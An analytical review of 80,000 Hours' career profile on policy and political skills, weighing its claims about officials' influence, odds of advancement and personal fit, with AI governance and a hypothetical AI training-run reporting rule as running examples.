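# 80,000 Hours on policy and political skills for AI governance careers

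## What the profile is and which skills it means

*Policy and political skills* is a career advice article about learning to get things done inside governments and other powerful institutions. It is published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to spend their careers on large global problems. 80,000 Hours calls the article a skill profile, meaning a guide to why a broad set of skills is useful, who it suits, and how to learn and apply it. AI policy is one of several applications, which also include pandemics and nuclear weapons. The opening example is a would-be public defender who went to work on criminal justice reform in the Executive Office of the President.

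Benjamin Hilton and Benjamin Todd wrote the profile. It first appeared on 18 September 2023, and 80,000 Hours updated it on 14 December. Its title is "Policy and political skills", but its web address still uses an older name, "political-bureaucratic". In June 2026, the 80,000 Hours *Topic archive* still listed the latest update under December 2023, but someone has edited the text since then. A copy saved in August 2025 uses "AI Security Institute", the name the British government gave its AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The edits were probably light, because the same copy describes the White House's 2023 executive order on AI in the present tense, months after President Trump revoked it.

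The profile belongs to a series on useful skills that 80,000 Hours launched in 2023. Staff at 80,000 Hours thought that readers were picking jobs for their immediate impact and neglecting career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, connections, reputation, good character and savings that put a person in a better position to do useful work later. They focused on skills because people who have useful skills can gain the rest more easily. The series began with eight skill sets: policy and politics, organisation-building, research, communicating ideas, software, engineering, experience with an emerging power such as China, and expertise in a pressing problem.

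80,000 Hours' *The most useful skills for making a difference* recommends choosing among the skill sets mainly by personal fit, which means how likely a person is to do well in a kind of work and keep doing it, compared with their other options. The reasoning is that each skill set is so broad that the differences in usefulness between them are probably small, while one person's fit for them can vary a great deal. Hilton and Todd's profile therefore needs to show only that government work belongs on the list, not that it is better than research or engineering.

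### Karnofsky's aptitudes

The older name recalls career advice that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published in 2021. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was 80,000 Hours' largest funder at the time. He thought that people planned too much around a particular job in a particular cause, when most of them could not predict where they would be in ten years. They could find out fairly soon whether they were good at a kind of work, so he proposed that they build aptitudes, his term for broad abilities that a person can develop in many jobs and apply to many problems. His list included "political and bureaucratic aptitudes", and 80,000 Hours has acknowledged that his advice partly inspired its series.

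The profile clearly draws on Karnofsky's advice. He suggested looking for an institution where you could imagine being happy, productive and motivated for a long time while playing by its rules, and 80,000 Hours lists this as a sign of good fit in nearly the same words. The profile also includes his next step, which was to take more or less any job there, perform well by the institution's standards, and judge progress by how quickly your career advanced by those standards. It repeats his question about how sustainable the work feels and his reason for asking it, which is that a lot of advancement in government depends on how long a person can stick with it.

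Beyond this core, Hilton and Todd argue at length that individual officials have influence, describe a way into government through outside expertise, and warn about the harm a well-placed person can do. They also qualify Karnofsky's test of progress by noting that promotion in the US Congress depends heavily on turnover, so a bad office that people keep leaving may promote its staff faster than a good one.

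The profile also covers a much wider range of careers than the fairly specific ability Karnofsky described. He meant people who would get an institution to give more weight to the long-run future. He treated helping an organisation reach its existing goals as a separate aptitude, and he listed think-tank staff who put ideas to policymakers under communication. The profile includes all of these people and replaces his focus on the long-run future with whichever global problems the reader considers most pressing.

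### What counts as using the skills

80,000 Hours defines the skill set in four steps. You first identify institutions that could matter for the problem you care about. You then learn to make useful contributions there, gaining experience, credibility, seniority and authority. Next, you move into roles closer to the problem. Finally, you use your position to improve policy or draw attention to something neglected.

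Somebody worried about engineered pandemics might specialise in counter-terrorism, technology policy or biomedical policy, then aim for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and try to rise within it. The speciality helps them get relevant jobs and tell good policies from bad ones. Many policymakers stay generalists, and they need expert advisers they can trust.

This is an odd definition of a skill because it describes a career, and any career that ends in an influential institutional position qualifies. Only one of the four steps is about learning, and credibility, seniority and authority are things a person acquires more than things they know how to do. "Skills" here means roughly "being effective in and around government", and the profile leaves the components fairly open.

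80,000 Hours separates policy research from policy implementation. Research means developing ideas for new policies and draws on the habits of an applied researcher. Implementation is closer to management and is valuable because it makes an important institution work better. Roles also range from technical specialist to politician. An engineer who advises a regulator may rarely deal with the public, while a candidate for office spends most of their time doing so.

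80,000 Hours also distinguishes government jobs from what it calls influencer roles, which shape government from outside. Think tanks, advocacy groups, universities, newspapers and companies offer these roles. They may suit people who want a smaller organisation, dislike political culture or care more about ideas than about applying them. Many people move between the two over a career. The distinction is less clear at AI companies. A lobbyist for an AI developer tries to influence government from outside, but a colleague who writes the company's internal safety rules already works inside a powerful institution. 80,000 Hours recommends both kinds of job to people interested in AI policy.

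### One proposal, three jobs

80,000 Hours sees three ways for a person with some influence to use it: devising new policy, getting an idea onto the agenda, and carrying out policy well. Its example of devising policy comes from compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development through the computing power it needs. To see how the three differ, suppose a government wants developers to report every training run above a certain size.

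Somebody first has to turn that wish into a rule. An analyst at a think tank might work out how much computation should trigger a report, whether the developer or the owner of the data centre should file it, and what happens if a company splits one run across several sites. In the United States, a lawyer would also need to check that the rule could survive a court challenge. This stage tends to be long. Think tanks, civil servants (career government employees, who normally stay when the administration changes), parties and advocates all rework a broad idea, then adjust it again after seeing how others respond.

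A finished proposal has to reach people with the power to act on it. The person who gets it to them might be a congressional staffer whose boss has promised to do something about AI but has no particular bill in mind. More publicity isn't always better. 80,000 Hours warns that a divisive framing or a partisan fight can make a measure harder to pass, and notes that officials can often adopt a proposal without any national debate. Its rule of thumb for people inside an institution is to be as senior as they can while still being responsible for a specific set of issues, because that puts them in touch with everyone from the top officials to their own peers.

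If the rule passes, an agency official has to design the form, decide what counts as an adequate answer, hire people who can understand the answers, and follow up with companies that don't reply. Laws are often vague on such points. A drug law may require "reasonable evidence" of safety and leave the agency to decide what is reasonable. A reporting rule for AI would leave similar gaps. The official who fills them is still making policy, which is why 80,000 Hours sees no sharp line between creating a policy and implementing it.

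### How policy entrepreneurs work

The profile is much better on which positions to seek than on what to do in them. For implementation, 80,000 Hours names the skills required, such as project management, planning, coordination and communication, without teaching them. It passes on advice to be friendly, to talk to people a couple of steps ahead of you and to get yourself invited to the right meetings. But the profile has almost nothing on how the agency official in the example could persuade an uninterested agency to share data the official needs, or on how to build a coalition of any kind.

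Part of the reason may be that few people have written this knowledge down. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* points out that many people who are good at this work are too absorbed in it to record how they do it. Thomas Kalil, who now leads that organisation, is an exception. He worked in the White House for sixteen years, under Presidents Clinton and Obama, mostly on science and technology. Hilton and Todd use him as one of their two examples and recommend his 2017 article, *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House*, to readers who want more detail. In it, Kalil describes policy entrepreneurs as people who find or generate new ideas and then see them through, from weighing the options to checking whether the policy worked.

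*Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) covers Kalil's work in the Clinton White House. He had a desk, a phone, a computer and a White House business card, but hardly anyone reported to him. His work depended on persuading people who were free to refuse, which he calls influence without authority. The business card helped because people turn up when the White House invites them to a meeting, and a junior official at a regulator can't count on that. Kalil is also describing his own successes, and he says that luck played a part in his career. Still, most of his methods don't need presidential backing.

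One of them is a question Kalil would ask visitors. He had them imagine fifteen minutes with the President, who is willing to phone anyone on the planet. Whom should he call, and what should he ask them to do? Many visitors could explain why their issue was important but could not answer. In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil turns the question into a writing exercise. You draft a press release that will come true, stating which organisation takes which action to achieve which goal. Every organisation in it has to be plausibly willing and able to act. Then you ask why taking part is in each organisation's interest, who could most credibly approach it, and what might help one that is willing but not able. Supporters of the reporting rule who did this exercise would have to name the agency that collects the reports and say why it would want the job.

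Agencies often do not want the job, or lack the staff for it. In an interview for Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, Kalil describes removing their excuses one at a time. He would ask whether the agency had an expert who could work on the project. If not, he asked whether it had the money to hire one. If it didn't, he asked whether it would provide a desk and a phone if the White House found someone for free. He also made requests easy for his own boss to grant. For example, he would ask whether the boss would send an email to a member of the Cabinet if Kalil drafted it, rather than hand over a problem.

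Making things easy for people requires knowing how their institution works. Kalil's best example, from his conversation with Wiblin and Harris, is the contrast between DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation. The foundation will keep funding physics indefinitely, so anyone who wants it to do something new generally has to find it more money. DARPA ends its projects after about four years, which frees roughly a quarter of its budget (then $3.5 billion) every year, and its programme managers bring their own ideas. So to get DARPA working on engineered pathogens, you would look for an excellent scientist with a good idea who was willing to move to Washington and pitch it.

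Kalil pays equally close attention to documents. Governments act through texts such as executive orders, bills, draft rules and calls for research proposals, and at any given moment a particular person is working on the relevant one. Kalil told Statecraft that he got lines into the State of the Union address by talking to the speechwriter. The hard part was building that relationship beforehand. Helen Brown Group, a firm that writes for fundraisers, summarises related advice from his article, which is to win over the key participants before a meeting starts and to consider bringing a document to shape the discussion.

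Kalil estimates that a policy's announcement comes about a third of the way through the work. Some agencies take a presidential instruction seriously, and others do the minimum because they are overloaded or were never keen on the idea. So he would end meetings by agreeing on the next step, and then check whether it had happened.

Kalil worked on incentive prizes, which pay whoever meets a stated goal, from their legal authorization through to their use by agencies. He told Wiblin and Harris that under Clinton he helped DARPA get the legal authority to offer them, and that under Obama he helped get every agency the authority to offer prizes of up to $50 million. Because Congress had put this into law, a later president could not simply cancel it by repealing an executive order. But agencies could still have ignored it, so Kalil recruited someone to lead a network of officials who would use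 the new authority. By 2019 the government's prize website listed more than 800 cases in which agencies had used it.

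## The case that individual officials can change policy

Kalil's career suggests that one official can get a lot done, but few officials work in the White House. 80,000 Hours makes a more general argument, which comes down to five claims:

1. Governments have enormous power.
2. They are important for solving the problems the reader cares about.
3. Individuals inside them have some say in how to use that power.
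4. A capable newcomer has a fair chance of reaching a post with a lot of influence.
5. So the expected impact of a government career is high.

"Expected" here means that each possible outcome is weighted by its probability, so a small chance of affecting something huge can be worth more than the certainty of affecting something small. Most of the doubt is about the third and fourth claims.

### What governments control

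In 2023, 80,000 Hours put the US federal budget at about $6.4 trillion a year, roughly the combined revenue of the world's 14 largest companies. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal spending to be $7.4 trillion in 2026. Governments can also tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and, in the end, use force.

Governments also work on the problems in question. 80,000 Hours mentions Britain's 2023 strategy against future pandemics, the US Defense Department's help to other countries in stopping the spread of biological weapons, and DARPA's research on AI systems whose decisions people can understand. But this kind of work does not always solve the problem. A later career review, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, describes how Congress responded to the opioid epidemic with major laws in 2016 and 2018. The laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl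 was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. The review uses the case to argue that government needs more thoughtful people. That seems reasonable, but the government also fell short here despite having power, money and public support.

### Dividing up the budget

80,000 Hours first argues that individual officials have discretion because their superiors are too busy to supervise everything. There are 535 members of Congress and about 4,000 political appointees, who are chosen by the sitting administration and usually leave with it. To show how much there is to supervise, 80,000 Hours divides the discretionary budget, then about $1.7 trillion, by the number of people at different levels. "Discretionary" here means that Congress sets the amount each year, unlike spending on programmes such as Social Security, which continues under existing law.

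The same calculation is possible with newer figures. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) lists discretionary spending of $1.88 trillion for 2026. *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, counts 2,035,344 employees in January 2026, excluding the Postal Service. The total has probably changed little since, because most of the recent net loss had occurred by January 2026. *Workforce Changes*, a running count by the federal personnel office (OPM), shows a net loss of 258,108 employees between 20 January 2025 and September 2026.

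FFXnow's *D.C. region has its fewest federal workers in at least 36 years* (2026) reports that the Washington region lost 62,100 federal jobs, or 16.5%, in a year, which implies that about 314,000 remained. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* counts 5,837 career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers, and just over 4,000 posts that a president can fill.

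| Group | People, 2023 profile | Budget per person | People, early 2026 | Budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | 2.04 million | $920,000 |
| Federal employees in the Washington area | 370,000 | $4.6 million | 314,000 | $6.0 million |
| Senior executives and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | 9,800 | $191 million |
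| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | 4,000 | $470 million |

Every figure has gone up because fewer people now share a larger budget, but nobody gained influence as a result. By this method, sacking half a department would double the influence of everyone left. Senior executives probably have less freedom than they did in 2023. President Trump told agencies to reassign them to suit his agenda and gave political appointees a larger part in managing them (Congressional Research Service, *The Senior Executive Service*, 2026).

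80,000 Hours suggests that using these budgets slightly more efficiently could be worth millions of dollars. By its own 2023 figures, a 1% improvement would be worth about $1.4 million a year for one of the 12,000 senior officials, but only $46,000 for the average federal employee in Washington. The average employee would need an improvement of more than 20% to reach $1 million a year.

Even these figures overstate junior staff's influence, because the table counts the same dollar in every row. If an appointee controls $425 million, the people below cannot control it as well. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this in a footnote and guesses that the method greatly overestimates the influence of junior people and underestimates that of senior ones. Its text also says that each member of Congress or appointee oversees over $1 billion on average, which is higher than the table's figure because it divides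 the whole $6.4 trillion budget among about 4,500 people. Dividing only the discretionary budget, as the table does, gives about $375 million.

Spending is only a proxy for influence, and 80,000 Hours notes that regulation and foreign policy barely show up in a budget. An official who drafts export rules for AI chips may oversee almost no spending. The table is therefore weak evidence for or against officials' influence on AI policy.

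### Evidence that individuals have discretion

The profile's main example is Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960. According to 80,000 Hours, she received her first drug to review a month later, a sedative called thalidomide. The manufacturer pressed her to approve it, but she insisted on more testing. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, only 17 of them born in the United States.

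Kelsey had a lot of legal power for someone so new. At the time, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. A reviewer who found the evidence incomplete could send the application back, and the 60 days restarted when the company resubmitted it. Kelsey did this repeatedly, until reports of harm arrived from Europe.

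So Kelsey had to keep saying no for long enough, but she didn't need to persuade Congress or the President. Most people who want to change policy want an institution to start doing something, and many others can stop them. Kalil needed Congress to pass a law before agencies could offer larger prizes, and then he needed the agencies to use it. A few AI policy jobs may resemble Kelsey's, such as reviewing applications to export advanced chips, but an official who wants a new reporting rule for AI developers is much more like Kalil.

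Kelsey is also famous because she was right. A reviewer who delays a good drug for a year may do great harm, but the patients the drug would have helped usually never find out.

A less dramatic case may be more typical. 80,000 Hours spoke to a junior British civil servant who determined how her policy area spent £250 million. She did this through careful discussions with senior civil servants, while ministers looked closely only at larger sums. This is believable, since busy people can't examine everything. But her seniors still had to agree, and the story doesn't show how differently someone else in her job would have spent the money.

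Congressional staff can also shape policy. The late senator Ted Kennedy, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, estimated that staff do 95% of the detailed work of drafting bills and negotiating their final form. A junior staffer explained that chiefs of staff are often too busy managing people to study policy, so they defer to assistants who have the time. But staffers don't make the final decision, and they have to write something their boss will put their name to. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics*, another later review, points out that career officials also work within limits, because elected politicians control their budgets, confirm appointments and write the laws that agencies enforce.

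80,000 Hours expects individuals to have the most freedom to shape policy where people care enough about an issue to allow a change but not enough to supervise it, where leaders have only vague goals, or where small details have large effects. The reporting rule for AI developers would probably meet all three conditions as long as few voters had heard of it. If it became an election issue, the official drafting it would have much less freedom, and opponents would try to counter every move.

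The broadest evidence comes from 80,000 Hours' conversations with mid-level and senior federal employees, most of whom gave an example of having had a large positive effect. Some said they had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, and others said they had moved billions to better uses. 80,000 Hours did not check these stories, and it concludes only that such officials feel they can sometimes have a large influence. Successful people are probably keener to talk about their work, and any large policy has several people who believe they were decisive.

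By contrast, many civil servants told 80,000 Hours that they don't feel they have much influence, which it explains by saying that many roles offer few opportunities. Both groups could be right if influence is concentrated in a small number of posts and moments. 80,000 Hours seems to believe something like this, since it compares government decisions to a negotiation between powerful groups, in which one person usually makes no difference but occasionally tips the balance. A collection of stories can't tell a newcomer how often that happens.

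### What lobbying shows

80,000 Hours argues that officials have discretion not only because their superiors lack time, but also because people in government can change their minds. Companies spend about $4 billion a year lobbying the federal government. 80,000 Hours reasons that they probably get back more than they spend, and that people who want social change could therefore have an effect too.

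Even successful lobbying would be weak evidence that a single junior official can change policy, because lobbyists are powerful outsiders with money, staff and clients whom politicians want to please. Some lobbying is also defensive. If two rival industries each spend $10 million and cancel each other out, policy doesn't change, though both may be acting sensibly because either would lose by stopping. The $4 billion spent on lobbying is only about 0.2% of the discretionary budget. If lobbying reliably paid for itself several times over, companies would presumably do far more of it.

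Research on how well federal programmes perform is more useful. Partnership for Public Service cites studies, including work by the political scientist David Lewis, which found that programmes led by political appointees perform worse than those led by career officials. It also cites evidence that agencies perform worse when appointee posts are vacant. So it seems to matter who is in charge. But the studies compare groups of managers, and don't show what one talented person would add. They also measure how well programmes are run, so they support the case for improving how government carries out policy more than the case for changing policy.

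### The odds of reaching an influential post

80,000 Hours says that a motivated graduate of a top university has a significant chance of reaching a high level in government, and supports this with three numbers. The first, that about 1 in 30 federal employees in Washington are in the Senior Executive Service, doesn't match 80,000 Hours' own head counts. Dividing 370,000 employees by 12,000 senior officials gives 1 in 30, but the 12,000 include 4,000 political appointees. The 8,000 senior executives alone are about 1 in 46. On the early 2026 figures, career executives are about 1 in 54.

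All of these figures are shares of the people working in Washington at one moment. A person's chance over a whole career could be higher, because several people hold the same post in turn. If a Washington career lasts thirty years and executives spend ten of them in the Senior Executive Service, three people would fill each post during one career, raising the chance from 1 in 46 to about 1 in 15. The chance would be lower if agencies hired many of their executives from outside, and lower still for someone who expects to leave after five years.

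The second number, a 1 in 40 chance that a congressional staffer will be elected to Congress, comes from 80,000 Hours' *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015), which does correct for turnover. The article estimates that of 100,000 current and former staffers aged 40 to 75, 102 were in Congress, or about 1 in 1,000. Members serve for 12 years on average, so the seats turn over about three times in those 35 years, and the chance of ever being elected rises to 1 in 330.

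To get from there to 1 in 40, the article assumes that 1 in 8 staffers want to be elected and that no other staffers ever are. The 1 in 8 figure is the author's "intuitive guess", made without a survey. If 1 in 4 staffers wanted a seat, the chance would be about 1 in 80. The profile gives 1 in 40 as the chance for anyone who becomes a staffer, leaving out the condition that they want to be elected. The article also warns that staffers may do well partly because they were already obsessed with politics and able to win a competitive job, so taking the job would not give everyone the same odds.

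The third number is the most doubtful. 80,000 Hours says that British students with strong academic records, great social skills and an interest in politics could have around a 1 in 3 chance of becoming a member of parliament (MP). This estimate comes from its *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?*, which looked up 22 former presidents of Oxford's student union and its main debating society, mostly from the 1970s and early 1980s. Ten had visibly pursued politics, and four of those had become MPs. It assumed that half of the people it could not find had tried and failed, which added two more and gave four MPs out of twelve.

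One more MP would have made the result 5 in 12, and one fewer would have made it 1 in 4. More importantly, these people had already won competitive elections at a university that produces many politicians. The article suggests the odds are worse for other politically minded Oxford students. It estimates odds of between 1 in 108 and 1 in 125 for a random graduate of Oxford's degree in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE). The 1 in 3 figure is therefore a poor basis for planning for a good student elsewhere who is interested in politics.

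80,000 Hours warns people considering a run for office in the United States that most campaigns lose. Winning a seat doesn't guarantee influence, because committee places and access to party leaders depend partly on seniority and loyalty.

### Putting the numbers together

The profile's figures include a 1 in 46 chance of reaching a post that comes with $142 million, but it never multiplies them. If you would improve the use of that money by 1%, the expected gain is about $31,000 for each year in the post. That is worth having, but some well-paid professionals give more than that to charity. A strong case for government work has to rest on what this calculation leaves out, mainly regulation and the occasional chance to affect something very large.

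80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* is an older and more careful attempt. It considers an Oxford PPE graduate who is set on a career in British politics, and gives that person 1/300 of the influence held by all MPs and ministers. It halves MPs' and ministers' share of influence over policy three times, to an eighth, to account for voters, other people in party politics, and bodies such as the civil service and regulators. It also assumes that policy determines half of what the government does with its money. With a budget of £720 billion, the graduate's expected influence comes to £150 million.

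The author cuts this again, to between £7.5 million and £75 million, because politicians have to bargain with each other and find it hard to direct their influence toward a specific result. Most of these fractions are guesses. The author found no academic consensus on how much influence each group has, and warns that the answer could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, this is a better model than the 2023 table because it reduces the estimate to account for everyone else's influence.

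People with unusual goals have few natural allies, and the author thinks that this alone could reduce their influence by up to three-quarters. Many readers of 80,000 Hours are probably in that position, since it encourages them to work on neglected problems. The profile describes neglect as an advantage because fewer lobbyists will be pushing the other way. Both effects seem real. Neglect helps an official who only needs others not to object, but hurts one who needs their active support.

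### The risk of doing harm

An official who can improve a budget by 1% can also make it 1% worse, a possibility the calculations so far have left out. 80,000 Hours warns that doing harm is especially easy in policy, because it is hard to know what helps and measures often have unintended consequences. The risk grows with seniority, since senior people hear less frank criticism and are more tempted to act dishonestly, either to keep their influence or because they believe the cause justifies it.

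80,000 Hours does not think this is a reason to stay away. Somebody has to hold these posts, and it would probably be better if more of those people were altruistic. It advises readers to work on their character and keep friends who will be honest with them before they have power. It also wants them to have a clear edge over a typical employee, such as specialist knowledge or more concern for the long-term effects of a policy. Without one, there is little reason to expect them to do more good than whoever would otherwise have had the job.

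This advice is sensible, but it relies heavily on the official's own judgement, which power can distort. Friends outside government may not understand the work well enough to spot a mistake, and colleagues who do may share the official's assumptions. 80,000 Hours says this can happen in election campaigns, where people gradually adopt their party's priorities and stop asking whether they could do more good elsewhere.

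80,000 Hours names three ways of accidentally doing harm in AI policy: linking AI safety to one political camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss; giving the impression that the risks are under control when they aren't; and suppressing technology that would have been very beneficial. The reporting rule for AI developers could do all three. One party might use it to attack the other. The agency might collect forms that nobody has time to read, while the public assumes someone is checking. Or the paperwork might drive out a small company with a useful product. Mistakes like these can last, because reversing a government policy is much harder than correcting a think tank's report.

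80,000 Hours recommends three precautions. Officials should ideally rule out anything that might have a big negative effect. They should also get training, build a network and learn from the field's experience, and take on projects that match their abilities and influence. The first is difficult to follow in AI policy, where acting and waiting can both be dangerous. Kelsey could treat delay as the safe choice because patients could manage without another sedative. An official deciding whether to hold up an AI system that might speed up medical research but might also help someone make a weapon has no similarly safe choice.

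## How to judge whether the work suits you

How well the work suits you partly determines whether you would do more good in a post than the next applicant. 80,000 Hours gives four predictors of fit: being able to build relationships, knowing of an institution whose rules you could accept, having the right citizenship, and being comfortable with political culture.

How well you build relationships affects whether you would be good at the work. The institution and its culture affect whether you could stand it for years, and your citizenship determines whether you are eligible. It helps to consider these questions separately, because many people are good at jobs they can't stand, and talented people who aren't US citizens still can't get a US security clearance.

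### The predictors

Many policy jobs involve getting to know a wide range of people quickly. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether you come across as competent and warm, want to help other people achieve their goals, and reliably stay in touch. You don't need all of this at the start, but you should want to get better at it. Social skills matter most for candidates for office and party staff, and least for specialists who apply technical knowledge to policy, though even specialists probably need them more than academics do. 80,000 Hours adds that some people do well in policy without being brilliant at networking, by researching policies or understanding their institution thoroughly.

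The predictors leave out reading and writing, even though these take up much of the day. TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025) warns engineers that once they have picked a speciality, their days will centre on taking in information and producing analysis. In Harvard Medical School's *Science Policy Careers Report* (2020), scientists working in policy credited their success to spoken and written communication more than to any other skill. They also often mentioned humility and respect, which an expert arriving from a university might not think to practise.

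80,000 Hours recommends talking to people late in their careers at an institution to find out whether you could bear working there for years. It suggests asking how long it takes to reach the post you want, what daily life is like in the meantime, and what you would have to do to succeed. The answers matter less if you plan to stay for only a year or two, or if you want an influencer role at a small organisation.

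Political culture can drive out people who are otherwise doing well. 80,000 Hours knows of some who took promising policy jobs and later found the culture a terrible fit. Experts told it that Washington puts a lot of weight on networking and internal politics, and that merit matters but isn't the main factor in who succeeds. Staff in a parliament or the White House are the most exposed to this culture, and people working on niche, technical or cross-party issues are the least, although a niche issue such as AI may not stay niche.

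Citizenship matters least at think tanks and companies, and it is no obstacle to working for your own country's government. 80,000 Hours says that in the United States, the most relevant jobs in Congress and the executive branch are open only to citizens or heavily favour them, and the key national security jobs require a clearance. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Policy Career Guides* (2025), a collection about careers in technology policy, describe the citizenship requirements in Congress as relatively loose. A foreigner should therefore check the rules for a particular job before ruling it out.

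### What research on political skill shows

80,000 Hours bases these predictors mostly on what people in and around government have told it. Psychologists have studied something close to the first one, which they call political skill. They define it as the ability to understand people at work and use that understanding to influence them. The standard measure is an 18-item questionnaire in which people rate themselves on statements such as "I understand people very well". It covers reading people accurately, influencing them, networking and coming across as sincere.

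*Political Skill and Work Outcomes* (Munyon, Summers and colleagues, 2014) pooled earlier studies and found that political skill predicts job performance even after accounting for personality and general mental ability. *Political Skill* (Blickle, Frieder and Ferris, 2018) reports modest correlations of 0.26 with how well people do their core tasks and 0.38 with how helpful and cooperative they are. If political skill and task performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.26 means that the more politically skilled of two random employees would do their core tasks better about 58% of the time.

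The results also varied across settings, with the plausible range of correlations for core tasks running from slightly below zero to about 0.5. Blickle and colleagues cite several studies in which the link was stronger in jobs with more social interaction, which fits 80,000 Hours' view that technical roles need these abilities less. *The Moderating Effect of Employee Political Skill* found no correlation with task performance in a business with strict procedures and centralised management.

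Another problem is that many researchers measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and a politically skilled employee ought to be good at impressing a supervisor. Blickle and colleagues report that reputation explains part of the link between political skill and performance. This matters to someone who wants to improve policy, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants to advance. Gerald Ferris, who helped develop the questionnaire, is also an author of both reviews.

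Nearly all of this research comes from ordinary workplaces, but *Politician Personality, Machiavellianism and Political Skill as Predictors of Performance Ratings*, by Silvester, Wyatt and Randall, studied 231 local politicians in England and Wales. The politicians rated their own political skill, and colleagues and council officials rated the performance of most of them. Those who reported more political skill got higher ratings for resilience and analytical ability. But once the researchers accounted for personality, age, gender and experience, political skill was no longer a statistically significant predictor of any rating by other people.

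Being outgoing did not predict those ratings either. Silvester and colleagues suggest that it may help with public speaking but get in the way of listening or quietly building alliances. Politicians who were less prone to anxiety got higher ratings for resilience and analytical ability, and conscientious politicians got higher ratings for resilience. Neither trait is among 80,000 Hours' predictors. However, party leaders had mostly nominated these politicians for a leadership programme because they seemed promising, and a study of people who have already done well may miss traits that keep others from getting that far.

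Political skill is also a poor guide to whether you could bear the work, and you can only find out by trying it. Munyon and colleagues found no significant link between political skill and psychological strain, so people who are good at office politics may find it as stressful as anyone else.

### Testing your fit

80,000 Hours recommends starting with small tests. A conversation with someone in the field takes a couple of hours, and an internship takes a couple of months. Often you can only find out by doing the job, so it helps to be willing to switch after a year or more if it isn't working. You mostly learn how somebody else experiences the work from a conversation, but an internship is a much bigger commitment and may mean moving to another city.

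Two exercises can help you judge whether the work suits you, and each takes no more than a weekend. In the first, you read a law or government paper that is central to your subject, such as the EU's AI Act, and write down its strengths, its weaknesses and what you would change. In the second, you watch a parliamentary committee debate the subject, work out what the two sides really disagree about, and plan what you would say if you spoke next. The useful signs are whether you got absorbed and which questions you would like to follow up, and the quality of the result hardly matters. Finding the text difficult means little, because legislation is hard for everybody at first.

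Tests like these are most informative when they resemble the job. Silvester and Wyatt (2018) describe a British political party that asked for help selecting its parliamentary candidates fairly. Applicants did a series of exercises and a critical-thinking test. Candidates who scored higher on critical thinking won a larger share of the vote in the 2005 general election, and their party's share rose more in their constituencies. This is better evidence than an applicant's own impression of whether politics would suit them, though an election result depends on much besides the candidate.

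The Horizon Institute for Public Service's guide *Testing your fit for policy careers*, last updated in January 2024, has more on testing than the 80,000 Hours profile. It groups tests by effort into those that take hours or days, those that take weeks or months, and those that can take years. It also distinguishes fit for policy in general from fit for a particular institution, role or policy area, and covers Congress, the executive branch and think tanks separately.

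This separation helps people avoid giving up on policy because of one bad placement. An intern who is miserable in Congress may dislike the low pay, the unpredictable hours or the constant changes of subject. Federal agencies tend to offer better pay, steadier hours and a narrower set of issues. They also used to offer much better job security, though cuts since 2025 have weakened that advantage.

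80,000 Hours and Horizon both think people should try tests that take little time and effort before more demanding ones, and that policy jobs differ enough to suit many kinds of people. Horizon is more useful for choosing between institutions, while 80,000 Hours has more on judging your progress once you have a job. The weekend exercises test your interest in the material, but you do them alone, so you don't learn how you would get on with colleagues or tolerate working in an institution. 80,000 Hours also gives little guidance on what counts as a bad result. It helps to decide that before each test, because a disappointing internship is easy to explain away afterwards.

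### Knowing whether you are on track

Once you have a job, you can ask Karnofsky's two questions: how fast are you advancing by the institution's standards, and how sustainable does the work feel? According to 80,000 Hours, another good sign is that people start inviting you to meetings with other agencies, asking for your view before a decision and including you socially. This is more likely if you become known as the expert on an important but neglected part of an issue. Having experienced colleagues who will give you an honest opinion is also encouraging, and they can tell you what normal progress looks like.

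You particularly need other people's help to judge your progress in Congress, where promotion depends so much on turnover. Two equally able people might start on the same day, one in a well-run office where legislative assistants stay for four years and the other in a badly run office where they stay for one. The second person may have a better title within eighteen months because their colleagues kept quitting, while the first may be learning more. It would be fairer to compare yourself with people in similar offices, or to look at what your boss now trusts you to do alone.

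Promotions can be misleading in other institutions too. *Getting ahead in murky waters* argues that when promotions depend on politics and relationships, politically skilled employees put more effort into their relationship with their boss, who then rates them as more promotable. In a workplace like that, a quick promotion is good evidence that you can advance but weak evidence that your work is good.

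These signs all measure success inside the institution. An official could show all of them by never raising an awkward question. Someone who took the job to improve policy needs a separate check, such as whether they can name a decision that would have been worse without their involvement.

### An engineer who dislikes networking

A machine learning engineer who is a US citizen might be interested in AI policy but dislike networking. Citizenship makes them eligible for most federal jobs, including those that need a clearance, although they would still have to pass the background investigation. They don't yet know whether they would be good at the work or could tolerate it.

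The engineer could spend the first weekend on the reporting rule for AI developers, reading an existing law on the subject and then writing a two-page memo on what size of training run companies should have to report. The memo would be useful practice anyway. Gordon (2026), in *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, says nearly every policy employer wants to see that you can set out a complex issue clearly and present options. If the engineer enjoys calculating the threshold but finds the law and the memo tedious, they should try once more with a different document. If that bores them too, they should look at technical work for government, such as testing AI models, before applying for policy jobs.

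The engineer should then talk to people, ideally at an agency, a congressional office and a think tank, as well as someone who has left policy. The engineer should ask each of them how they spent the previous week and how much of it they spent persuading people.

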